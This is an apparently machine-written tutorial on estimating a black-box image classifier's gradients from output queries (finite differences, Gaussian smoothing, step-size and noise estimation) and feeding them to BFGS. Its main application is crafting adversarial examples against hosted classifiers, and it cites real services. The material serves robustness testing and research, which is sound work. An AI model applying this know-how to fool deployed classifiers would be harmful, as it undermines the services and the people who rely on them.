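# Using BFGS to search a black-box classifier's inputs with gradients estimated from its outputs

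## What is being searched for, and why is back-propagation unavailable?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of n numbers and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. For example, a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is a list of 784 brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier returns ten scores, one per digit. Security researchers search for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier misclassify it. Others look for the kind of input that raises a class's score the most. In both cases the classifier stays fixed, and an optimiser adjusts the input until a chosen output moves in the desired direction.

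Most efficient optimisers use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input number changes slightly. Back-propagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, requires access to the network's internals. It is unavailable for a black-box classifier, which lets users submit inputs and see the outputs but nothing else. One alternative is to estimate the gradient from the outputs of many queries and pass it to BFGS, an optimiser named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno.

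BFGS takes gradients as input and estimates curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes from place to place, so the phrase "estimating gradients with BFGS" conflates two separate tasks. The textbook chapter *Quasi-Newton Methods* describes the whole family of such optimisers this way. The user supplies a gradient at every step, and the method builds a model of the function by measuring how the gradients change. In one dimension, if the slope is 4 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 2, the curvature is about 2. BFGS does the equivalent in n dimensions, but it has to be given the gradients, which for a black-box classifier must be estimated from queries.

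*Foolbox*, a software toolbox for testing classifiers (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), separates computing gradients from searching with them. It offers one search that runs L-BFGS, a low-memory version of BFGS, on true gradients, and an "approximate" one that differs only in computing the gradients numerically. An exception to this separation is *A quasi-Newton method with no derivatives*, which derives formulas that build up both the gradient and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, from function values alone. Those are not the standard BFGS formulas, though, and the abstract calls the resulting algorithm "still crude".

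### What the searcher can see

Most of the literature on these searches comes from computer security, where researchers call the search an attack and classify attacks by what the attacker can see. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its weights, and "black-box" for one who can submit queries but knows little or nothing else. Some black-box systems return scores, which are real numbers such as probabilities, while others return only the label of the predicted class.

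The difference matters because estimating a slope requires an output that changes when the input changes slightly. A probability might go from 0.843 to 0.841, but a label stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps, so the basic method fails with label-only access. Real services have differed in what they return. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, described a detector of unsafe-for-work images, sold by the company Clarifai, that returned a probability for any picture. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only some of the top classes, and those scores did not sum to one. Google Photos returned labels without scores. When a service lists only top classes and the desired class is missing, the searcher has no score to improve. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that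 deployed systems rarely expose scores at all. If that is right, estimated gradients suit a minority of public services, along with cases where an owner or auditor has scores and lacks only gradients.

### Why back-propagation needs the model's internals

Write f(x) for the class loss, a number computed from the outputs that falls as the classifier moves towards the desired answer. The gradient of f with respect to the input is the list

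g(x) = (∂f/∂x_1, …, ∂f/∂x_n),

whose i-th entry is the rate at which f changes when input number i changes and the others stay where they are. A small step against g lowers f faster than an equally long step in any other direction.

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. By the chain rule, the network's gradient is a product with one factor per layer. Each factor contains the layer's weights and the slope of its non-linear function at the values that reach it for this input. Back-propagation computes the product starting from the output, and a single pass gives all n entries of g. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains that in the input search the weights stay fixed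 and the image changes. Someone who sees only the final scores has neither the weights nor the intermediate values, so they cannot compute any of the factors in the product.

Back-propagation is most commonly unavailable because a cloud provider hosts the model and returns predictions but keeps the weights. In other cases the searcher has the weights, but back-propagation gives no useful gradient. For example, a component that rounds its input has zero slope almost everywhere, so the chain rule returns zero even if larger changes to the input strongly affect the output. Brendel and colleagues note that designers can add non-differentiable elements as a defence. Output differences may still capture the overall slope across such a component if the probed inputs are far enough apart.

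Back-propagation can also be unavailable because the software doesn't support it. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied TensorFlow Lite, a popular framework for running models on phones, which has no interface for gradients or intermediate outputs. They extracted 244 TensorFlow Lite models from Android apps. Existing tools converted only 16 of them into a form that supports gradients, while the researchers' own tool converted 92.6%. Attacks on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks built on look-alike models. If the model file is available, conversion is therefore worth trying before querying the model, since it may make back-propagation possible.

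### The quantity to minimise

The usual search starts from a given input x0 and looks for a nearby input that the classifier treats differently. As an optimisation problem it reads

minimise ‖x − x0‖² + c · f(x), with 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 for every i.

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance from the starting input, which keeps the change small. The second is the class loss, weighted by a positive constant c. The condition keeps every input number in its allowed range. Only f requires queries, because the searcher can compute the distance term's gradient, 2(x − x0), exactly. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS on a problem of this form when they first reported adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong or chosen answer.

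The constant c sets the trade-off between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried values from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits. The search rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but it changed the picture more than necessary. They recommend the smallest c that works and look for it by bisection. This takes little extra computation with back-propagation, but for a black-box classifier each trial value of c requires another search with its own queries.

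Two class losses are in common use. Both start from probabilities, which a network produces by applying the softmax function to its raw scores, or logits. If z_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / S, where S = exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … over all the classes.

For a search aimed at a chosen class t, a targeted search, the cross-entropy loss is f(x) = −log p_t(x). It falls as the probability of t rises. The margin loss compares t with its strongest rival:

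f(x) = max{ (largest log p_i(x) among classes i ≠ t) − log p_t(x), −κ }.

When the first entry in the braces is negative, t has the highest probability and the search has succeeded. The constant κ ≥ 0 sets how far t's log-probability must exceed that of the next most probable class before the loss stops falling. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the two are equal. An untargeted search, which accepts any wrong answer, instead pushes the original class's log-probability below that of the most probable other class.

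Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, put the margin loss in this form because Carlini and Wagner's version used logits, which a black-box classifier does not normally return. They justified the logarithm as a way of taming lopsided probabilities, since a well-trained network often gives nearly everything to one class. The softmax formula supplies a stronger reason. Taking logarithms gives log p_i = z_i − log S, and log S is the same for every class, so it cancels when one class is subtracted from another:

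log p_i − log p_t = z_i − z_t.

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, whose natural logarithms are about −0.170, −2.170 and −3.170. The first two logarithms differ by 2, as the first two logits do. The black-box margin loss therefore equals the logit loss, provided the service returns true softmax probabilities with enough digits. If it rounds 0.042 to 0.0, the difference between the third logit and the others can't be recovered.

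This equality matters in practice. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on digits, with true gradients and randomly chosen targets. Using the tanh substitution described below, a margin loss on plain probabilities succeeded in 44% of cases and the same margin on logits in 100%. They attribute much of the trouble with probability-based losses to c. A target's probability is almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large later. For one loss built on p_t alone, the average c they needed was a million. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, though it succeeded every time, with an average change of 4.35 in Euclidean distance against 3.47 for the logit margin.

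When gradients are estimated from queries, whether cross-entropy does harm depends on whether the attack is targeted. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues tested both losses with gradients estimated from output differences. On one digit classifier, single-step untargeted attacks succeeded 92.9% of the time with the logit margin and 51.6% with cross-entropy. Targeted attacks succeeded 29.9% and 30.0% of the time, and with repeated steps both losses came close to 100%. Cross-entropy probably does worse in the untargeted case because its gradient can become too small to measure easily from outputs. The gradient of log p_y, where y is the original class, is a sum over the other classes, with each term weighted by that class's probability. If p_y is 0.999, those weights add up to only 0.001. The gradient of the targeted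 loss −log p_t, where t is the target class, doesn't shrink this way, because its sum includes the original class, which carries nearly all the weight. The margin loss is therefore the safer default, and it is clearly better for untargeted searches.

### Keeping every input in range

A picture with a brightness of 1.3 is not a picture, and a service may reject it. One remedy is to give the limits to the optimiser. L-BFGS-B, a variant of L-BFGS, accepts a lower and an upper bound for each input number and searches only between them. Plain BFGS has no such facility, so it needs the other remedy, a change of variable. The searcher writes each input number as

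x_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

and lets the optimiser move w_i instead. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x_i always lies between 0 and 1 whatever value w_i takes, and the constrained problem has become an unconstrained one. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, do exactly this: they start from w = atanh(2x − 1), the inverse of the formula, and run BFGS on w.

The substitution shrinks the gradient for pixels near black or white. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to w_i is the slope with respect to x_i multiplied by 2x_i(1 − x_i). This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01, and zero for a pixel at exactly 0 or 1, where w_i is infinite. Most pixels in an image of a digit on a black background are exactly 0 or 1. Carlini and Wagner avoid the infinite values by replacing ½ with a slightly larger number, but pixels near 0 or 1 still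 change slowly.

In their tests, the choice of remedy made little difference with the best loss functions. For the logit margin, the average change was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 when they clipped each step back into range. They used Adam, an optimiser that doesn't model how the input numbers interact. The result may not carry over to BFGS, because the tanh substitution directly alters its curvature estimates. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) still starts from the same objective and substitution.

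### Near a given input, or anywhere at all

The searches described so far stay close to a starting input. A search can instead look for whichever input scores highest for a class. Simonyan and colleagues start from an all-zero image and maximise the class's logit minus a penalty λ‖x‖², where x is the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the same kind of gradient ascent for any unit in a network and notes that it finds a local maximum. In *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) treat the results of the two kinds of search as opposite errors. The first produces false negatives, which are pictures that people recognise but the classifier misses, and the second produces false positives, which are meaningless pictures that the classifier confidently assigns to a class.

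The change of goal affects which loss a black-box searcher can use. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit rather than the probability because the probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall, and maximizing it gave them less clear images. A searcher who sees only probabilities can recover differences between logits but not a single logit, because the log of the softmax denominator, log S, changes with the input and cancels only in a difference. The searcher therefore has to use log p_t or the margin instead.

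This search can work from scores alone, without any gradient. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) randomly mutated images and kept those the classifier scored highest. Within 50 generations, this produced static that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Larger images were harder, and on a classifier with 1,000 classes, mutating pixels one by one reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. Mutating a small program that draws regular patterns reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and people still could not tell what most of the pictures were meant to show.

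## How can output queries alone give a gradient?

A slope is a change in output divided by the change in input that caused it, so two queries that differ slightly in one input number give an estimate of one slope. Repeating this for each input number estimates the whole gradient. Other schemes change all the input numbers at once in random patterns. All of these methods fail if the change in input is too small, because the classifier returns a limited number of digits and the effect is lost in rounding.

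### A two-number example

A classifier with two inputs and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its probability for the target class is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x_1 − x_2))),

and the search starts from x0 = (0, 1). There 2x_1 − x_2 = −1 and p = 0.269, so the classifier picks the other class. The searcher wants to raise p without moving far, and therefore minimises

f(x) = −log p(x) + ½[x_1² + 4(x_2 − 1)²].

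The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second is a penalty on distance from x0, and it is four times as large for a change in x_2 as for the same change in x_1. In this example f includes the penalty, and the inputs may take any value.

Someone who knew the formula could calculate the gradient exactly. The slope of −log p with respect to 2x_1 − x_2 is −(1 − p) = −0.731, and the chain rule multiplies this by 2 for x_1 and by −1 for x_2. The penalty has zero gradient at x0, so the full gradient is (−1.462, 0.731). A black-box searcher has to estimate it from returned values of p.

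### Changing one input number at a time

Let e_i be the list that has 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so that x + h·e_i is the input with its i-th number raised by h. The Taylor series gives

f(x + h·e_i) = f(x) + h·g_i + ½h²·f_ii + …,

where g_i is the slope the searcher wants and f_ii is the second derivative in the same direction. Subtracting f(x) and dividing by h gives the forward difference:

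[f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)] / h = g_i + ½h·f_ii + …

If the second derivative never exceeds M in size between the two points, the error is at most Mh/2. This is called truncation error because it comes from cutting the Taylor series short. Estimating the full gradient takes n + 1 queries, one at x that all the differences share and one for each of the n input numbers.

With h = 0.01, the example uses three values: f(0, 1) = 1.313262, f(0.01, 1) = 1.298730 and f(0, 1.01) = 1.320782. Subtracting the first value from each of the other two and dividing by 0.01 gives estimated slopes of −1.453 and 0.752. The exact slopes are −1.462 and 0.731, so the errors are 0.009 and 0.021. These match the formula, since the second derivatives at x0 are 1.79 and 4.20, and half of each times 0.01 is 0.0089 and 0.0210.

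Most of the error in x_2 comes from estimating the penalty's gradient, which can be computed exactly. Taking differences of −log p alone and then adding the penalty's true gradient gives (−1.458, 0.732) from the same three queries.

A central difference queries both sides of x:

[f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h.

In a central difference, the second-derivative terms are the same on both sides and cancel, leaving an error of at most M₃h²/6, where M₃ bounds the third derivative. Halving h therefore quarters the error, whereas it only halves the error of a forward difference. Estimating the gradient this way takes 2n queries. In the example, four queries with h = 0.01 give (−1.46211, 0.73106), which is correct to about 0.00001.

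Formulas that use more points cancel more error terms. Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026), in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*, show that for n inputs and step size h, a one-sided formula whose error shrinks like h^q needs qn + 1 queries, and a centred one with even q needs qn. These formulas help only if the function is smooth enough, and the number of queries still grows with the number of inputs. When the outputs carry random noise, Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, proved that the number of evaluations needed to minimise a strongly convex function (one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) grows with the square of n. Under the standard smoothness assumption, extra smoothness improves the dependence on accuracy but not the dependence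 on n.

### Changing all the input numbers at once

A searcher can also draw a random direction u, whose n entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and query x + hu. To first order the output changes by h times the sum of all the products g_j·u_j. Dividing by h and multiplying by u_i gives g_i·u_i² plus cross terms of the form g_j·u_j·u_i. On average u_i² equals 1 and each cross term equals 0, so the average is g_i. With N directions u_1, …, u_N the random-direction estimate is

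ĝ = (1/N) · Σ_k { [f(x + h·u_k) − f(x)] / h } · u_k.

Estimating the gradient from N directions takes N + 1 queries, or 2N if each direction is paired with its opposite. Subtracting f(x) doesn't change the estimate's average, but it is essential in practice because each term would otherwise contain f(x)·u_k/h, which averages to zero but grows without limit as h shrinks.

When the entries of u follow a normal distribution, the method is called Gaussian smoothing. The average of ĝ is then the exact gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at x is the mean of f over a Gaussian distribution of width h centred on x. Natural evolution strategies, which Ilyas and colleagues used against image classifiers, reach the same formula by treating x as the centre of a Gaussian distribution of candidate inputs and moving the centre to lower the average loss. Smoothing is useful when outputs are coarse,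 because the smoothed function has a slope even where f changes in steps, but the distribution must be wide enough to cover several steps.

Simultaneous perturbation is a version that uses only two queries. It draws one direction Δ, often with entries +1 or −1 chosen by coin flips, and estimates

ĝ_i = [f(x + hΔ) − f(x − hΔ)] / (2h·Δ_i).

In the example, Δ = (1, 1) measures the sum of the two slopes, −0.731, and returns (−0.731, −0.731), which has the wrong sign for x_2. Δ = (1, −1) measures their difference and returns (−2.193, 2.193). The average of the two estimates is the exact gradient, but a single draw gives only one of them. Each entry's error consists of the other entries' slopes, so it grows with the size of the gradient. *Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations* (2020) finds that, for this reason, the worst-case squared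 error of such schemes has no upper limit unless something is known about the gradient's size.

### How many random directions are enough

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, compared the schemes by a common standard. They asked how many directions each needs for the error to be at most a fraction θ of the true gradient's length:

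‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ θ‖g‖, with θ < 1.

The negative of any estimate that meets this condition points downhill. Forward differences meet it with n directions if the noise is small enough. About 36n/(δθ²) Gaussian directions are provably sufficient, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For directions drawn uniformly from a sphere, the sufficient number depends less strongly on δ but still grows in proportion to n.

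For a digit picture with n = 784, and with θ and δ both ½, the Gaussian formula gives about 226,000 directions, far more than are needed. The paper's exact result for a linear function is a better guide. With N directions, the squared relative error averages (n + 1)/N. A typical relative error of ½ therefore takes N = 4(n + 1), or 3,140 directions for the digit picture, and a relative error of 0.1 takes 78,500. Forward differences have no truncation error on a linear function, so they recover its gradient exactly with 784 directions.

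Their simulations, with 10,000 trials for each number of directions N on a linear function of 32 variables, agree with the exact result. With one direction, the relative error never fell below 1. With 128 directions, four times the dimension, it fell below ½ about half the time. The formula predicts a typical value of √(33/128), or 0.51.

An estimate that is poor by this standard can still be useful. On a linear function without noise, the dot product of ĝ with the true gradient is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and a small step against ĝ never increases the function. On a digit picture, fifty directions give an error about four times as long as the gradient itself, but they take 51 queries instead of 785. Using fewer queries per step means taking more steps, however. Berahas and colleagues point out that a method with two evaluations per step must take steps n times smaller,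 so it needs about n times as many. They conclude that random directions have no advantage in standard optimisers such as line-search methods, though they allow that some noisy settings might favour random directions. BFGS is one of these standard optimisers, and it also subtracts successive gradients, which makes accuracy more important.

Making the random directions perpendicular to one another removes most of the disadvantage. With n such directions of equal length, the cross terms cancel exactly instead of on average, and Berahas and colleagues show that the error bound is the same as for forward differences. This can help with images, where changing a single pixel may move a score by less than its last reported decimal place. A pattern that adds or subtracts h at every pixel typically moves the score √n times as much, or 28 times for a 784-pixel image of a digit. The pattern is also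 a longer step, which increases truncation error, so it helps mainly when the limits on each pixel prevent a longer single-pixel step.

### Choosing the probing step

Truncation error on its own would favour the smallest possible h. Rounding and other noise pull the other way. Suppose each returned value of f differs from the underlying smooth function by at most ε_f, the noise level. The two values in a forward difference can err in opposite directions, so their difference is wrong by up to 2ε_f, and dividing by h magnifies this. The total error is at most

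Mh/2 + 2ε_f/h.

The first term rises with h and the second falls. Setting the derivative, M/2 − 2ε_f/h², to zero gives the best step and the error bound that goes with it:

h = 2√(ε_f/M), with an error of at most 2√(M·ε_f).

For a central difference the bound is M₃h²/6 + ε_f/h, which is smallest at h = ∛(3ε_f/M₃). The table shows both cases with M = M₃ = 1. Rounding changes a number between 1 and 2 by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit format and up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit format. Rounding a probability to two decimals changes it by up to 0.005.

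| Returned values | ε_f | Best forward step | Error bound | Best central step | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00049 | 0.00049 | 0.0056 | 0.000016 |
| Two decimals | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

These bounds apply to one slope, and the error of the whole gradient, measured as a Euclidean length, can be √n times larger. For a digit picture with two-decimal outputs, the forward-difference bound is 28 × 0.14, or about 4, so a true gradient much shorter than that could be lost in the error. Central differences lower the bound to about 0.85 but need nearly twice as many queries.

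The best step depends on M, which the searcher rarely knows, but a rough guess is enough. If h is c times the best value, the error bound is (c + 1/c)/2 times its minimum. An h that is off by a factor of 2 raises the bound by 25%, and one that is off by a factor of 10 makes it about five times as large. Since h depends on the square root of M, a guess for M that is four times too large makes h wrong only by a factor of 2. Using a step meant for a different noise level is much more harmful, because the right steps in the table range from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹. In the experiments of *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022), methods based on finite differences were highly sensitive to noise and performed worse when the step did not match the noise level.

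The noise level must be that of the loss, −log p, rather than of p itself. An error of 0.005 in p becomes an error of about 0.005/p in the loss. At the example's starting point, where p is 0.27 after rounding, that is 0.019. At p = 0.02 it is about 0.25, and below 0.005 the service returns 0.00, which has no logarithm. A targeted search often starts where the target's probability is tiny, so two-decimal outputs may provide no usable gradient at first. 32-bit floating-point outputs avoid this problem because they keep about seven significant digits even when p is small.

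The example shows how much the step size h matters when p is given to only two decimals. With h = 0.01, the three true probabilities are 0.2689, 0.2729 and 0.2670. All three round to 0.27, so the estimated gradient of −log p is (0, 0). With h = 0.3, the rounded probabilities are 0.27, 0.40 and 0.21, and the estimate is (−1.31, 0.84). Both entries are off by more than 0.1, but the estimated direction is about 6 degrees from the true one.

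### Why a default step can return zero

Many people use finite differences without choosing to. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) notes that established optimisation codes often switch to them when the user supplies no derivatives. In SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, the function approx_fprime computes forward differences with a default step of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. According to the documentation of an older release, the function is mainly used by optimisers such as SciPy's BFGS routine.

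The default step is the square root of the 64-bit machine precision (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), and it is close to the best 64-bit step in the table. An example in SciPy's documentation differentiates 200x² at x = 1 with a step of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is the default times √200. The true slope is 400, and the function returns 400.00004208. The excess is almost exactly the truncation error Mh/2, with M = 400.

Most neural networks compute in 32 bits, and rounding the input to 32 bits can erase the same default step. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, four times the default step. If a pixel's brightness is 0.5 or above, adding the step and rounding to 32 bits gives back the original value. The classifier then receives the same picture twice, and the estimated slope is exactly zero. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the new value falls halfway between two 32-bit numbers, so rounding either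 removes the step or doubles it, depending on the pixel's last binary digit. Below 0.25, the step is unchanged.

A step that survives must then change the output. A 32-bit loss between 1 and 2 can change only in increments of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is eight times the default step, so every estimated slope is a multiple of 8. A true slope of −1.46 would lower the loss by 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ over one step, less than a fifth of an increment, so the estimate will usually be 0 and occasionally −8.

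In the two-number example, a 32-bit classifier with SciPy's default step gives a gradient of exactly zero for −log p, because all three queries return the same p. Rounding removes the step on x_2, since 1 + 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1. The input keeps the step on x_1, which starts at 0, but the classifier then computes 2x_1 − x_2. The result falls exactly halfway between −1 and the next 32-bit number, and standard rounding returns −1. The penalty's gradient is also zero at x0, so an optimiser that stops when the gradient is close to zero would stop at its starting point and report success. With h = 0.0005, the same 32-bit classifier gives both slopes to within about 0.001.

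A second SciPy routine, *approx_derivative*, bases its relative step on the least precise number type in the input or the returned value. It uses the square root of that type's precision for a one-sided difference and the cube root for a central one. In 32 bits these are about 0.00035 and 0.0049, close to the best steps in the table. But if the user's code converts the classifier's scores to 64 bits before returning them, and the input is also stored in 64 bits, the routine will use the tiny 64-bit step. Setting the step explicitly is safer, and *approx_fprime* allows this through its epsilon argument.

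Saving queries as image files also limits the step size. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels per pixel, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and a change of less than half that amount is lost to rounding. The best forward step for 32-bit outputs, 0.00049, is therefore too small to use. With M = 1 and h = 1/255, the forward-difference error bound is 0.002, four times the best value. For central differences, the best step of 0.0056 is close to one level, so the error bound rises only from 0.000016 to 0.000018. The 8-bit limit hardly matters with two-decimal outputs, because the best forward step is then 0.14, or 36 levels.

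With 8-bit images, a step along a Gaussian direction usually produces fractional pixel levels, so the searcher should round the perturbed image before querying the classifier and compute the estimate from the changes actually made. Directions with entries of +1 and −1 avoid this problem, since h = 1/255 then moves each pixel by exactly one level. A pixel that is already fully black or white can move only one way, so its slope needs a one-sided difference, with a negative step if the pixel is white.

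### Measuring the noise

The number of decimals in a rounded probability gives its noise level. The level is harder to guess in other cases, for example when errors build up over a network's many 32-bit operations or when a service randomises its outputs. Moré and Wild's ECnoise procedure (*Estimating Computational Noise*, 2010) estimates the level from a few queries along a line.

The procedure takes the function's values at m + 1 equally spaced points and builds a difference table. The first column of differences subtracts each value from the next, the second does the same to the first column, and so on. If the points are close together, the differences of a smooth function shrink quickly from column to column, because the k-th difference is proportional to the k-th power of the spacing. The differences of random noise don't shrink. For independent errors with standard deviation ε, the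 k-th difference has variance ε²·(2k)!/(k!)². The later columns therefore contain almost pure noise, and the searcher can recover its level with

σ_k² = [(k!)²/(2k)!] × (mean square of the k-th column).

Moré and Wild illustrate this with cos t + sin t plus random noise of standard deviation 0.001, sampled at seven points 0.01 apart. The second column of differences contains 0.00215, 0.00233, −0.00335, −0.000296 and 0.00114. Their mean square is 4.53 × 10⁻⁶, and the factor for k = 2 is 4/24, so the estimated standard deviation of the noise is √(7.55 × 10⁻⁷), or 0.00087. The first column gives 0.00665, which is far too high because the function's slope still dominates those differences. ECnoise accepts a column's estimate when the estimates from three consecutive columns agree within a factor of 4 and the column contains both positive and negative entries. The second column passes both tests.

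ECnoise needs six extra evaluations for random noise and eight for deterministic noise, where the same input always returns the same value. Its theory assumes random errors, and Moré and Wild describe ECnoise's success on deterministic computations as surprising. That success matters here because a fixed network's rounding errors are usually deterministic. ECnoise estimates the standard deviation of the errors, but ε_f in the step formula is an upper bound on their size. For errors spread evenly between −ε_f and ε_f, the bound is √3 times the standard deviation.

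Coarse rounding can make the table fail. If seven queries close together all return 0.27, every difference is zero, and so is the noise estimate. The points must be far enough apart for the output to change several times. In *Estimating Computational Noise on Parametric Curves*, Menickelly (2024) questioned the method's restrictions on where the points may lie, with computationally demanding functions in mind. When queries are limited, a searcher would rather reuse points from earlier in the search than query a new row of evenly spaced ones.

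### Finding the step by search

Even when the noise level is known, the step formula still needs M, the bound on the second derivative. *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations* (Moré and Wild, 2010) gives a procedure for computing near-optimal difference estimates of a noisy function's derivatives. It estimates the second derivative from three points and puts it into the step formula. The procedure makes at most two attempts at this estimate and accepts one only if the measured curvature is well above the noise. In *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021) found that the procedure often failed when the noise level was as high as 0.1. They also objected that one of its tests compares changes in f with the size of f, so adding a constant to the function can change the result.

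Their own method looks for the step directly. For a trial step h along one coordinate t, it computes the ratio

r(h) = |f(t + 4h) − 4f(t + h) + 3f(t)| / (8ε_f).

The weights 1, −4 and 3 cancel both the constant and the slope, leaving 6h² times the second derivative. The noise in the three values adds up to at most 8ε_f, so it shifts r by at most 1. Otherwise, r is approximately 3Mh²/(4ε_f), where M now stands for the size of the second derivative at t. At the best step, r is therefore about 3. The method accepts any h for which r lies between 1.5 and 6, increasing h when r is too small because noise dominates, and decreasing it when r is too large because curvature dominates. It multiplies or divides h by 4 until it has one step that is too small and one that is too large, then repeatedly bisects the interval between them. An accepted step lies roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 times the best one,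 which raises the error bound by at most about 43%.

In the two-number example with two-decimal probabilities, the noise level ε_f of −log p at the start is 0.019 for x_1, so the method's starting value for the search is (2/√3)·√ε_f = 0.159. The probability at x_1 = 0 is 0.27 throughout the search.

| Trial h | p at x_1 = h | p at x_1 = 4h | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.159 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 1.2 | too small |
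| 0.637 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 11.2 | too large |
| 0.398 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 5.5 | accepted |

The accepted step gives a slope of (−log 0.45 + log 0.27)/0.398 = −1.28, compared with the true slope of −1.46. The search took five new queries, because the second trial reused the first trial's point at 4h as its point at h. Calculating the slope required no more queries, since both values were already in the table.

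Repeating five queries for every pixel's slope would add up to a large number. Shi and colleagues searched separately along each coordinate when they combined the method with L-BFGS, but their test problems had at most 110 variables. A picture needs fewer queries if we search for the step size along only a few pixels or random directions and use a typical result for the rest. This is reasonable because a step that is wrong by a factor of 2 raises the error bound by only 25%.

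The search works on several functions for which simpler rules choose poor steps. In tests on cos t at t = 1, with noise levels from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1, its forward steps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.63, and Shi and colleagues report consistently good results across that range. If the second derivative is close to zero, r never reaches 1.5 and h keeps growing until the search hits its limit of 20 iterations. A large step is right in that case, although for a picture the allowed range of brightness stops the growth earlier.

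A nearly flat function is harder. One of their test cases is (e^t − 1)² at t = −8, with a noise level of 0.001. The first and second derivatives are tiny there, but the function rises steeply once t is above zero, so a step computed from the local second derivative can be far too large. The search gave a step of about 1. Even at that step, noise can contribute up to 0.002 to the estimate, while the true slope is only about −0.0007. The same problem can arise near the original image when the classifier is confident. No choice of h can recover a slope that lies below the noise, so the searcher then needs the margin loss or outputs with more digits.

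## What does BFGS do with the estimated gradients?

BFGS combines the gradient with its current estimate of curvature to choose a direction. After moving, it subtracts the old gradient from the new one and uses the difference to correct the curvature estimate. The formulas are the same whether the gradients come from back-propagation or from queries. The main practical difference is in choosing how far to move. Back-propagation provides the slope used for this with almost no extra computation, but estimating it from outputs requires queries.

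### From gradients to a direction

Near the current input x, BFGS approximates the loss after a step d by a quadratic function:

m(d) = f(x) + gᵀd + ½dᵀBd.

Here gᵀd is the dot product of g and d, and B is a symmetric n × n matrix that approximates the Hessian. BFGS keeps B positive definite, which means that dᵀBd is positive for every non-zero d. The model is then shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Setting its gradient, g + Bd, to zero gives that point:

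d = −B⁻¹g = −Hg, where H = B⁻¹.

If H is the identity matrix, the direction d is −g, as in plain gradient descent. Otherwise H lengthens the step in directions of low curvature and shortens it in directions of high curvature. Because H is positive definite, gᵀd = −gᵀHg is negative, so d points downhill as long as the estimated g is accurate enough.

After a move, write s for the step, x_new − x, and y for the change in gradient, g_new − g. On a quadratic function, y is exactly the Hessian times s. On any other smooth function, y is the average Hessian along the step times s. BFGS therefore requires its next matrix to satisfy the secant equation:

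B_new s = y.

In one dimension, this is the earlier calculation, where a slope that rises from 4 to 6 over a distance of 1 gives a curvature of 2.

Multiplying both sides by sᵀ gives sᵀB_new s = sᵀy. A positive definite B_new makes the left side positive, so no such matrix exists unless

sᵀy > 0.

The curvature condition holds when the slope along the step is higher at the end than at the start. A classifier's loss curves downwards in some places, and a step there can violate the condition.

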